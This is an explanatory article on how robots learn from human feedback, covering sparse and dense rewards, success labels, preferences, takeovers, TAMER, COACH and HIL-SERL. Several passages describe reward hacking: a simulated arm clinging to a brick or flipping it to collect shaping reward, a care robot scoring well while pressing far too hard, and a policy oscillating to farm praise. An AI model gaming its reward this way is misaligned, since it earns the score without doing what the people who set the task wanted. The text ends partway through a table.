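# Learning from Human Feedback in Robotics: Success Labels, Preferences, Reward Models and Conversation

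## How a robot learns from reward, and what people can tell it

Learning from human feedback is an approach to robotics in which people shape a robot's behaviour by judging its actions, correcting them or talking to the robot. The feedback can range from one button press after a failed attempt to a whole conversation. Engineers use this approach when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write a program that produces it or a formula that scores it. Many methods build on reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error, and many start from a neural network that has already learned to imitate people operating robots.

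Suppose a robot arm with a gripper and a camera has to set a table for one person, with a plate, a fork, a knife and a cup.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

At each step, the arm receives an observation, which consists of the camera image and the angles of its joints. A policy is the function, usually a neural network, that chooses the next action from the observation. Here, the action is a small movement of the gripper. The movement changes the scene, the camera captures a new image, and the cycle repeats, perhaps ten times a second. A trajectory is the record of observations and actions in one attempt. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory, such as the two seconds in which the gripper closes on the cup.

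The reward is a number that scores what happened at each step. Adding up the rewards of a whole attempt gives the return, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37. The same policy can produce different attempts, because a cup sometimes slips, so reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, gives the standard form of this objective.

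After some attempts, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, so that actions that led to a high return become more likely. Then the arm tries again. The hard part of the update is credit assignment, which means working out which of several hundred small movements caused the result. In the basic form of the loop, the arm learns about good table-setting only through the reward, so what it learns depends heavily on who writes the reward and how.

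### Sparse and dense reward

The simplest choice is a sparse binary reward, which the arm receives only at the end of the attempt: 1 if the table is correctly set and 0 if it is not. With a dense reward, the arm receives scores throughout the attempt. It gets some reward for reaching the plate, more for lifting it, and more again as the plate nears its place.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, compared rewarding only success with also rewarding progress towards it. Their simulated arm had seven and a half seconds to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When the only reward was 1 for a finished stack, the arm never learned the task, because random movement almost never produced a success to learn from. The researchers then gave a reward of 0.125 for getting the fingers around the brick and 0.25 for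 holding it at least three centimetres above the table, but the arm learned only to grasp. It learned to stack after they added rewards that rose smoothly as the hand approached the brick and as the brick approached its target.

The extra terms also caused problems. In some versions the arm held on to the brick indefinitely, because letting go would have ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. In others it flipped the brick over, because the formula measured height from the wrong point on the brick. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour that scores highly on the reward without doing what the person wanted. The sparse reward can't be exploited in these ways, and Popov and colleagues found that it was enough by itself when they started attempts partway along trajectories that a trained policy had already completed, which put the arm close enough to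 success to receive the reward.

A simulator stores the position of every object, so computing the distance from the cup to its place takes one line of code. Popov and colleagues relied on this kind of information. A real camera provides only pixels, so to compute the same distance, someone has to build a vision system that finds the cup or fit the room with sensors. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists examples from earlier projects, which used thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, and an accelerometer to detect the state of a door. Each new task needs its own equipment. This extra engineering also defeats much of the purpose of learning from images, which was to avoid building a separate vision system by hand.

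A network can learn to estimate progress from images instead, and these estimates are improving. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 24 simulated tasks, mostly from a standard benchmark, to predict which of two scenes deserved the higher reward. It ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by between 6% and 70% of the full range. Accuracy dropped for larger differences, partly because two nearly identical images can have very different rewards. The network could not, for example, identify the exact frame in which an object slipped from the gripper. General-purpose models do worse without special training. *DenseReward* (2026) tested two of them against a reward model trained partly on synthetic failures, and their errors were about three and a half times as large.

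Video can fail to show things that matter to a task, such as how hard a robot presses. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes the reward code, and includes a small study in which two people rated videos of the results. On simple tabletop tasks, their ratings of whether the robot had finished the job agreed well with the benchmark's score (a correlation of 0.78). On simulated care tasks, where success depends on contact force, the correlation was only 0.36. One simulated robot scored well on the benchmark's own reward for scratching a patient's itch, even though it pressed on the arm with over three kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Two raters are a small sample, but that reward was clearly wrong regardless of their ratings. Similarly, a table-setting reward that checks only final positions would not penalize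 a robot for slamming the plate down.

### Learning by imitation, and vision-language-action models

Imitation learning does not use a reward. A person steers the arm through the task by remote control, the system records the camera images and the person's actions, and the policy learns to reproduce the person's action for each observation. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, training minimises the difference between the policy's action and the person's. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) calls this the most direct and widely used approach when such recordings exist. It also now takes less money and effort. Singh and colleagues objected in 2019 that demonstrations burden the user, but *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes arms that cost about €225 in parts and a popular method that learns a single task from as few as 50 demonstrations.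 That method needs retraining whenever the conditions change. Cloning also gives the arm no measure of its own success, so if it drops the fork in a way that no demonstrator did, it has no example to copy and no score to improve.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, extends imitation to many tasks at once. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text, answers in text, and has learned from web data what cups and forks look like and what people call them. They then train it on robot recordings so that it produces movements. Yao and colleagues define a VLA as a single architecture that handles images, words and actions together. Some models encode each action as a token, much like a word, while newer ones often generate continuous movements. The trained policy takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup to the right of the plate"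 and moves the arm to carry it out.

More data has steadily improved these models, but recordings cannot cover every kitchen. *Teach and Grow* (2026) cites studies in which VLAs understood an instruction but failed to carry it out reliably in unfamiliar conditions, and names online reinforcement learning as one of the field's responses. Today, people often give feedback at this stage, when the robot can already set a table, though not well. Their judgments drive its fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller and more specific set of data.

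### One attempt, six kinds of feedback

Suppose a robot arm lays the plate, fork and knife well, then picks up the cup by its rim and sets it down so close to the edge of the table that it falls. Singh and colleagues observe that a user can often say whether an outcome was successful more easily than write a program to check it. But a person watching could also give other kinds of feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions, including how long a stretch of behaviour it covers and how many answers the person can choose from.

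A success label marks a whole attempt as either a success or a failure, so it carries at most one bit of information about several hundred actions. Here the label is "failure", which doesn't show that three of the four objects were in the right place.

With one button for good and another for bad, a person can respond during the attempt, for example by pressing "bad" as the gripper takes hold of the rim. There are still only two possible answers, but each now applies to a particular moment. People react late, though, so the press may coincide with the movement after the one that prompted it. The press also doesn't show whether the grip, the speed or the direction was bad.

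For a comparison, the person watches a second attempt, in which the cup stands safely but the fork lies on the plate, and prefers it to the first. This judgment is called a preference. The person doesn't need a fixed standard for a well-set table, which helps when quality is a matter of degree. But a preference doesn't show why the person chose one attempt, how much better it was, or whether either was acceptable. Singh and colleagues add that comparing is hard early in training, when every attempt may be equally bad. One preference provides little information, but Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that many of them can train a reward model, a network that predicts how a person would score behaviour.

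A takeover, which papers usually call an intervention, gives the robot more information. The person seizes the controls as the gripper nears the rim, grasps the cup by its handle and places it well away from the edge. This shows the robot when something was going wrong and what to do from there, but not why the person intervened. They may have objected to the grip, the path or the speed. The minute before the takeover is also ambiguous. Metz and colleagues note that a learning system can interpret a person's silence as agreement, but the person may have looked away.

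The person can also give a language correction, such as "Hold the cup by the handle." This identifies the feature that matters, and it applies to cups the arm has not yet touched. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, puts judgments about features in a separate category called descriptive feedback. The sentence doesn't specify where the fingers go, how hard they close or which joints turn, so the robot needs a way to translate the words into a change of behaviour. Metz and colleagues describe the simple option of a sentiment classifier, which turns an utterance into −1, 0 or +1. That would reduce the remark about the handle to a negative score and lose the information about where to hold the cup.

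A conversation can settle some of what a single sentence leaves open. Suppose a person asks for the cup to be further from the edge, sees the arm overshoot, says "too far", and then mentions that the guest is left-handed. Each remark depends on the ones before it and on what the arm did in between, so "too far" means nothing by itself. It may still be unclear whether the cup should go on the left only tonight or from now on. The person has also spent several minutes on one cup, while a success label would have taken a second.

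### When feedback arrives, and how long its effect lasts

People can give any of these signals before the robot starts learning or while it learns. For offline feedback, annotators label a fixed set of recorded attempts, perhaps a thousand, once, at their own pace and without a robot in the room. Later projects can reuse the labels. For online feedback, people judge what the current policy is doing. This is harder to arrange because somebody has to be available during training, but it covers mistakes that nobody foresaw.

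Singh and colleagues trained a robot on tasks such as pushing a mug onto a coaster. Its reward came from a classifier, a network that estimated from the image how likely it was that the task was done. The user first supplied example images of success. A classifier that learns only from a fixed set of images is easy to exploit, because the policy can reach unfamiliar situations that the network mistakes for success. So at regular intervals the system picked the image that the classifier rated most likely to be a success, out of everything the robot had seen since the last question, and asked the user whether it was one. Each "no" corrected an error in the classifier that the policy was exploiting or about to exploit. The robot learned with 25 to 75 answers per training run, over one to four hours of robot time. An earlier method that took all its examples of success in advance typically needed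 about 50,000 images.

Feedback differs in how long it lasts as well as in when it arrives. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways new information can change what a robot does. Fine-tuning changes the policy's weights. In-context learning leaves the weights alone and adds the instruction, demonstration or correction to the policy's input, along with the camera image. If the remark about the left-handed guest exists only in that input, the arm changes its behaviour at once, without training, but reverts when the software clears the session. Training on the remark takes longer, but the change remains after the session is cleared.

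The way feedback changes a robot's behaviour only loosely predicts how long the change lasts. Huang and colleagues point out that a robot can save a correction to an external memory and retrieve it weeks later without any training, and that some methods adjust a few weights during a task and can reset them afterwards. To find out what produced an improvement, they suggest deleting the stored correction, or restoring the old weights, and seeing whether the old behaviour comes back.

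## Why a success-or-failure signal teaches slowly

A success label is quick to give, requires no skill with the robot's controls, and can serve directly as a sparse binary reward. But learning from labels alone is slow because the robot may almost never succeed, each label carries little information, and no label shows which of the robot's actions mattered. Labels also don't show how well or how carefully the robot did the task, and collecting more of them doesn't change that.

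### Four limits

A robot that succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts needs 1/p attempts, on average, to reach its first success. If the table-setting arm succeeds 1% of the time, it needs 100 attempts on average, but it has a 37% chance of no success in the first 100 and a 5% chance of none in the first 300. Until the first success, every attempt gets the same label, so the learning algorithm can't tell which attempts were better. This is the exploration problem, and long tasks make it worse. An arm that places each of four objects correctly 30% of the time, independently, sets the whole table in only 0.8% of its attempts.

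Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, encountered this problem on four simulated tasks, including pushing a button and unplugging a charger. They rewarded two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, for success at the end of each attempt, and neither solved the tasks.

Even when successes do occur, a label carries little information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. When one answer is more likely than the other, the average information falls, according to Shannon's entropy formula:

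H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts, a success-or-failure label carries about 0.29 bits on average. A success is rare and carries 4.3 bits, but 19 labels out of 20 are failures, which carry 0.07 bits each. At a 1% success rate, the average falls to 0.08 bits. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time also gets 0.29 bits per label, because its rare failures are as informative as the first robot's rare successes. Labels are therefore most informative when a robot succeeds about half the time, and they become less informative as it improves beyond that.

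One label also covers every action in an attempt, which makes it hard to tell which actions caused the result. This is the credit assignment problem. The simplest learning rule makes every action in a successful attempt more likely and every action in a failed attempt less likely, including the careful placing of the plate before the cup fell. Only averaging over many attempts separates the good actions from the bad. Suppose the arm succeeds 40% of the time when it grasps the cup by the handle and 20% of the time when it grasps the rim. It takes about 40 attempts with each grip before the gap between the two success rates is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. A person could have pointed out the better grip in one sentence. Many algorithms also train a second network to estimate the chance of success from each moment, so that a sudden drop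 in the estimate points to the mistake, but that network has to learn from the same labels.

The last limit is that gentle and rough placements both earn a 1, so collecting more labels won't separate them. The policy may learn either one, depending on which it finds first or on details of the training objective. Discounting, for example, makes a quick success worth more than a slow one, so the arm learns to move quickly even though the labels don't reward speed.

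### Guessing a hidden sequence

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how much faster an idealised learner could learn from a more informative signal. In each round, the learner chooses an action and receives feedback, usually in words. The action also earns a reward that the learner never sees. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the task and discards those that the feedback contradicts.

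They measure difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest possible series of attempts in which each one could still surprise the learner. An attempt can surprise the learner if two hypotheses both fit all the feedback on earlier attempts but predict clearly different rewards for this one. If the dimension is small, the learner needs only a few pieces of feedback to work out which behaviour earns the reward. If the feedback is random text, the dimension is infinite.

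Xu and colleagues calculate the dimension for a learner that must find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, with |S| options per step. Their example is mathematical, but a simplified robot task can have the same structure. Suppose setting the table takes five decisions, such as which object to pick up first and where to hold the cup, and each has ten options, only one of them right. The reward is 1 if all five decisions are right and 0 otherwise. The table below compares four kinds of feedback. O(…) describes how difficulty grows, ignoring constant factors. The counts of attempts follow from the rules of the example, and the last column applies the entropy idea to a random first attempt.

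| Feedback | Difficulty | Worst case for 5 steps with 10 options | Information in the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | O(\|S\|^L) | 100,000 attempts | 0.00018 bits |
| Which step is the first wrong one | O(\|S\|L) | 46 attempts | 0.52 bits |
| The first wrong step and its correction | O(L) | 6 attempts | 3.7 bits |
| All the correct steps | O(1) | 1 demonstration | 16.6 bits |

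With only a success label, the learner has to try combinations, and in the worst case the right one is the last of 10⁵. If the feedback identifies the first wrong step, the learner can work out one step at a time. It needs at most nine wrong tries for each of the five steps, so it succeeds by the 46th attempt. If the feedback also corrects that step, the learner fails at most once per step and succeeds by the sixth attempt. A demonstration shows the whole answer, and the learner only has to copy it.

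The gap widens as the task grows. With a sixth step, the worst case for success labels rises from 100,000 attempts to a million, while naming the first mistake takes at most 55 attempts and correcting it takes at most seven. Xu and colleagues prove a slightly looser bound for naming the first mistake, |S|L + 1, which is 51 attempts for the five-step task.

These results assume that the learner can interpret the feedback, which formally means that it can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with what it was told. The true description of the task must be among the learner's hypotheses, and the learner must know what reward each hypothesis implies. The feedback may be noisy, but it must be unbiased, meaning that no wrong hypothesis may fit better than the true one on average over many replies. Occasionally naming the wrong step does limited damage, but a person who always blames the grip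 when the real problem is speed breaks this assumption, and the guarantee weakens with the size of the error.

The example also exaggerates how much detailed feedback would help a robot. It has one correct sequence of separate choices, but people can set a table in many acceptable orders, and a gripper moves continuously. A person watching may also notice a mistake only several steps later. Xu and colleagues tested their learning algorithm on text versions of Battleship and Minesweeper, not on a robot. The ratio of 100,000 to 46 therefore can't be used to predict the difference on a real robot arm. The reason for the ratio still applies to robots. Feedback that locates a mistake lets the learner solve a long task in pieces, which a single verdict on the whole attempt can't do.

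A small experiment suggests the same. In *Is Feedback All You Need?*, McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023) trained agents on recorded random behaviour in a grid world that gives a reward only for reaching the goal. A program added template sentences that reported each completed sub-goal or explained why an action had failed. Agents trained with these sentences did better in new situations, even when the sentences stopped after training. The program always described events correctly, which a human trainer can't be expected to do.

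### What people do with a reward button

Early systems that let people press a button for good or bad during an attempt added the presses to the reward and left the learning algorithm unchanged. This works only if people use the button the way the algorithm expects.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested this with 18 people, who each taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. Participants could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time. They could click on an object before sending a reward to mark the reward as being about that object, but the learning algorithm ignored the mark. The researchers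 told participants that they could give Sophie feedback but not instructions.

Many participants tried to tell Sophie what to do anyway. When Sophie stood facing the shelf, 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray. Since no correct sequence of actions leads to an empty bowl on a shelf, the reward made sense only as a hint to pick the bowl up. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. A reinforcement-learning algorithm credits a reward to what has just happened, so a hint about the bowl would have strengthened whatever Sophie did before it.

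People also gave more praise than criticism, with an average of 69.8% of their rewards being positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still performing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on negative rewards because Sophie didn't visibly react to them. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, apparently because participants saw that their feedback was working. The researchers had expected people to tire and give less feedback over time.

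An algorithm that maximises total reward can learn to collect praise without completing the task. Suppose a person gives +1 whenever the arm moves towards the cup and −0.5 whenever it backs away. The arm then gains 0.5 each time it moves forwards and back, and it can repeat this for the whole session without picking up the cup.

Seventeen of the 18 participants still taught Sophie the task, so the mismatch slowed learning without preventing it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) adapted Sophie to its teachers by letting it accept guidance about its next action. A second user study found significant improvements on several measures of learning.

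### TAMER: predicting what the person will approve of

Another response was to treat human feedback as a direct label on what the robot has just done, rather than as a reward to add up over time. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, observe that a person who judges an action has already thought about its consequences. Someone who presses "good" when the robot grasps the handle has taken into account that the cup will later stand safely on the table, so the algorithm doesn't need to work out those consequences again.

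Their method, TAMER, trains a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how the person would rate action a in situation s. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating, without considering the ratings that future actions might receive. This amounts to a discount factor of zero and removes the incentive to go back and forth in front of the cup. The person also gains some control over exploration, because repeated criticism lowers an action's predicted rating until another action has a higher one. When the person doesn't respond, TAMER leaves the model unchanged, because the person may have stopped paying attention.

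The press comes after a delay, so TAMER has to estimate which action it refers to. Knox and Stone assume that each press is about a single action. They use a probability distribution of reaction times to calculate how likely the person was to be responding to each recent action, and that probability is the action's share of the credit. In one of their tasks, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the press comes at the end of an action, that action gets no credit because it began less than 0.2 seconds earlier. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. TAMER combines the descriptions of these actions in the same proportions, predicts a rating from the result, and adjusts its model to bring the prediction closer to the person's rating.

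Nine people trained TAMER agents to play the computer game Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, while comparable methods that learned from the game's own score had made little or no progress. But after thousands of games, the best of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. Most of the human trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. In a second task, 19 people trained a simulated car to get out of a valley by rocking back and forth. Their agents did better than a well-tuned reinforcement-learning algorithm for the first five attempts and about the same after that. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other 15.

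Human feedback therefore sped up early learning in both tasks, but in Tetris the trainers' judgment limited how well the agent could play. TAMER needs a person who can judge an action within about a second. Knox and Stone left open what to do when an action's effects are hidden or appear much later, as when a cup looks safe but tips over once someone fills it.

### COACH: people reward improvement

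Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent gets better. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's ratings depend on what the learner already does. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They rated each step from −50 to 50.

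The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, some participants saw it walk straight across the green squares, some saw it take a safe detour, and some saw it take the shortest safe route. In the third round, all participants saw it take the detour, starting with the same first step. Those who had watched the dog cross the green squares gave that step an average rating of +9.8. The average was −18.3 among those who had already seen the detour twice and −10.8 among those who had seen the shortest safe route. Individual ratings varied widely, and the last two groups did not differ reliably from each other, but both differed clearly from the first. Participants tended to praise the step if it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and criticise it if it showed no progress.

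MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback resembles a quantity that reinforcement learning already uses, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the return the learner can expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the return it can expect from its usual behaviour. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. If a dog nearly always crosses the green squares, V is about 2 and the detour has an advantage of about +4. If the dog always takes the shortest route, V is 10 and the detour has an advantage of −4. The advantage of a good action also shrinks towards zero as the learner adopts it, which fits the way trainers stop praising behaviour once it becomes routine.

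The COACH algorithm uses a person's feedback as an estimate of the advantage. Positive feedback makes the recent action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Without feedback, the policy doesn't change. To allow for reaction time, COACH applies feedback to what the robot was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier. It also keeps a fading record of earlier actions so that one piece of feedback can affect several of them.

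One of the researchers tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, by training it with a game controller that sent feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. Its record of earlier actions faded within about a second when the trainer pressed +1 or −1, but lasted for minutes with +4, so the trainer could use +4 to reward a whole sequence at once. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or moving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, in under two minutes each.

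TAMER learned three of the five behaviours and tended to forget earlier ones. In one test, the trainer rewarded the TurtleBot many times in quick succession for standing still in front of the ball, and TAMER learned to predict a high rating for it. Later, the trainer rewarded standing still only once. TAMER treated this smaller reward as the correct rating and lowered its prediction, and the robot drove forwards. COACH would have strengthened the behaviour after any positive reward. One of COACH's developers did the training, so the comparison shows what COACH can do with an expert but doesn't show how ordinary users would fare.

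Later work found weaknesses in COACH as well. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) predicts that its standard update makes firm habits hard to correct. When a robot chooses a bad action 99% of the time, criticism changes its preference for that action only about a fiftieth as much as when it chooses the action half the time. The TurtleBot used a variant of the update that avoids this. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can settle on poor behaviour under each of three ways a person might give feedback, and proved that a modified version converges under all three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method from hand-built image features to raw pixels in Minecraft.

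Marking good and bad moments still doesn't show the robot what to do instead. Najar and colleagues note that the robot must try different actions until it finds the best one. An experiment by Chisari and colleagues suggests how much this limits learning. Ten people took part, and every robot began by imitating ten demonstrations of its task. In one condition, people could only mark parts of an attempt as good or bad, and the policy learned from the good parts. In another, they could also correct the robot's movements with a remote control. The table shows how often the trained robots succeeded.

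| Simulated task | Ten demonstrations only | Good/bad labels added | Labels and corrections added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a microwave | 78% | 81% | 92% |
| Push a button | 25% | 41% | 94% |
| Take the lid off a saucepan | 28% | 42% | 96% |
| Unplug a charger | 20% | 32% | 95% |

Training with labels alone took slightly longer, 22 to 29 minutes against 16 to 21 minutes with corrections. People corrected between 14% and 27% of the robot's steps. Part of the gap comes from the experiment's design, which left the parts labeled bad out of training, so the policy never learned from criticism. Chisari and colleagues also found that people timed their labels imprecisely, so some poor actions were labeled good.

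### What other remedies leave in place

Engineers can address the limits of success labels by collecting more human feedback. They can also get more information from attempts the robot has already made, reward its progress automatically, start training from demonstrations, or run far more attempts in simulation.

Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, also records a failed attempt as a success at a different goal. Suppose the arm had to put the cup on a marked spot but left it 20 centimetres to the left. The method stores this attempt once as a failure to reach the marked spot and once as a success at reaching the place where the cup ended up. The policy takes the goal as part of its input, so it learns from the second copy how to move a cup to a chosen place and can later apply this to the marked spot. Almost every attempt now contains a success,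 so the policy can learn from its failures and the exploration problem becomes much easier.

The method makes credit assignment easier only by providing more successes to average over, since each stored copy of an attempt still has a single result for the whole attempt. It also needs a program that can check any outcome against any goal. Such a program can check whether a cup stands at certain coordinates, but probably not whether a table looks inviting. The ambiguity also remains, because an attempt that crashes the cup down in the wrong place counts as a success at reaching that place.

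Potential-based shaping adds a dense reward in a way that prevents the robot from exploiting it. Ng, Harada and Russell published the method in 1999. An engineer first writes a function Φ, the potential, that gives each situation a score for progress. At every step, the robot then receives an extra reward for the change in that score:

extra reward = γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

The intermediate scores cancel out when these extra rewards are discounted and added up over an attempt. If Φ is zero at the end of every attempt, the total is −Φ(starting situation), whatever the robot did in between. The extra reward therefore can't change which policy is best. This kind of shaping would not have rewarded the arm in Popov and colleagues' experiment for continuing to hold its brick. With a potential of 0.25 for holding the brick and a discount factor of 0.99, the arm would gain about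 0.25 when it grasped the brick and lose 0.0025 for each further step it spent just holding it.

Shaping gives the robot information during the attempt, which helps with both exploration and credit assignment. But someone has to write Φ and measure progress, and on a real robot that again requires finding the cup in a camera image. The guarantee also means that shaping can't reduce the ambiguity. If a gentle placement and a rough one were equally good under the success label, they are still equally good after shaping.

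Demonstrations give the robot more information than success labels, because they show a successful attempt, including the action at each moment. In the experiment by Chisari and colleagues, raising the number of demonstrations from 10 to 100 increased the success rate of pure imitation from 25% to 80% for pushing the button and from 20% to 74% for unplugging the charger. A demonstration can also show a careful way of doing the task, which removes some of the ambiguity, but it doesn't show which details matter. If every demonstrator turned the cup's handle to the right, the robot can't tell whether this was a rule or a coincidence. When the robot later improves on the demonstrations through success labels, credit assignment becomes a problem again, and a careless success earns the same reward as a careful one.

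Simulation makes it practical to run many more attempts. At a 1% success rate, a million simulated attempts contain about 10,000 successes, which is enough to make up for the low information in each label and to average out much of the credit-assignment problem. A program has to do the labelling, because a person who spent one second on each attempt would need 278 hours. Simulation works best when success is easy to compute and the simulated physics is close to real physics. It doesn't make the label less ambiguous, and a policy that bangs cups down may do no damage in a simulator that doesn't model breakage.

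Success labels also have advantages over richer feedback. Knox and Stone note that a trainer may know that an agent did badly without knowing why, and that some machines, such as helicopters, are too difficult for most people to demonstrate. A person can still judge whether the agent succeeded in those cases. A robot may exploit errors in a learned score, but a person who sees a fallen cup is unlikely to call it a success. HIL-SERL and π*0.6 train physical robots with success labels and human takeovers, while Freeform Preference Learning compares sparse rewards with preferences on a real robot.

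An engineer could try to remove the ambiguity by making the label stricter, so that an attempt counts as a success only if the arm sets the table gently, without rushing, and with everything well aligned. This brings back the exploration problem. If the arm sets the table in 20% of its attempts but meets the stricter standard in only 2%, the average wait for a success rises from 5 attempts to 50. The label still doesn't show whether a failed attempt was rough, rushed or crooked.

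## HIL-SERL and π*0.6: success labels combined with human takeovers

HIL-SERL, from the University of California, Berkeley, and π*0.6, from the company Physical Intelligence, have taught physical robots hard tasks using rewards based on little more than whether the robot succeeded or failed. In both systems, a person could also take over the controls when the robot went wrong.

### The case for a binary reward

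Robots learn slowly from success labels, but the labels score only the result that a person wants. A dense reward for table-setting has to assign values to reaching, gripping and lifting, and a robot can collect those rewards without finishing the task, as the arm that held on to its brick did in Popov and colleagues' experiment. With a binary reward, nobody has to choose those values. The same definition of success also works for folding a shirt and plugging in a cable, although the two tasks share no measure of progress.

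A binary reward also doesn't specify how the robot should do the task. An imitation policy learns its demonstrators' pace, including their hesitations, while a policy trained on success can drop them. Discounting encourages this because a reward counts for more the sooner it arrives.

Success labels work much better once imitation has brought a robot close to a 50% success rate, where the labels are most informative. The best argument for binary rewards therefore assumes that people first show the robot roughly what to do, and the labels are then used to learn which variations work.

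### HIL-SERL: a person beside the robot

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns most tasks in one to two and a half hours on a real robot. It extends SERL, an earlier system that learned from demonstrations and a success reward, without human takeovers.

In HIL-SERL, a person first steers the robot through the task about ten times, which takes around five minutes and yields some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. A classifier trained on these examples then judges from the camera images whether the task is done, and the robot gets a reward of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The classifier's accuracy on test examples is usually above 95%. Reward hacking is still possible because one false success can earn the whole reward, so the researchers collect more examples where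 the classifier errs. In tasks that involve grasping, they also subtract a little from the reward for each gripper action.

Next, the person records 20 to 30 successful demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise. A network called the critic learns to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return of action a in situation s. The learning algorithm, RLPD, moves each estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

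Here s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action that the current policy would choose there. The action that completes the task has a target of 1. The action before it leads to a situation that the critic now scores at about 1, so its target is about γ, and earlier actions get their targets in the same way. One label at the end of an attempt gradually produces a score for every action in it, and the policy shifts towards the actions with the highest scores.

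This update is off-policy, meaning it works no matter who chose the action, so HIL-SERL can learn from demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's old attempts together. The system stores human data and practice data separately and draws half of every training batch from each. If the human store holds 2,000 steps and the practice store holds 20,000, each human step is drawn about ten times as often as each practice step.

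While the robot practises, the person watches with a hand on a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the arm. When the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't undo, the person briefly steers it. Takeover steps go into both stores, and the robot's own steps go only into the practice store. The critic scores human actions by what they led to, so the policy doesn't simply copy them and may find better ones. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success in long takeovers, because the critic then overestimates the robot's chances of success and training can become unstable.

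The main baseline was HG-DAgger, an imitation method in which a person also takes over but the policy only copies that person's actions. HG-DAgger received the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. The table shows some of the tasks.

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
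| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Push a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Mount the top of an IKEA shelf | 1 h | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each of these tasks, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Imitation averaged a 49.7% success rate across all the HIL-SERL tasks. Human takeovers became rarer during HIL-SERL's training and eventually stopped, while HG-DAgger kept needing them.

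Luo and colleagues then removed parts of the human signal. To compensate, they gave the versions without takeovers 200 demonstrations instead of 20 to 30.

| What the robot learned from | Memory card | Dashboard panel |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 0% | 0% |
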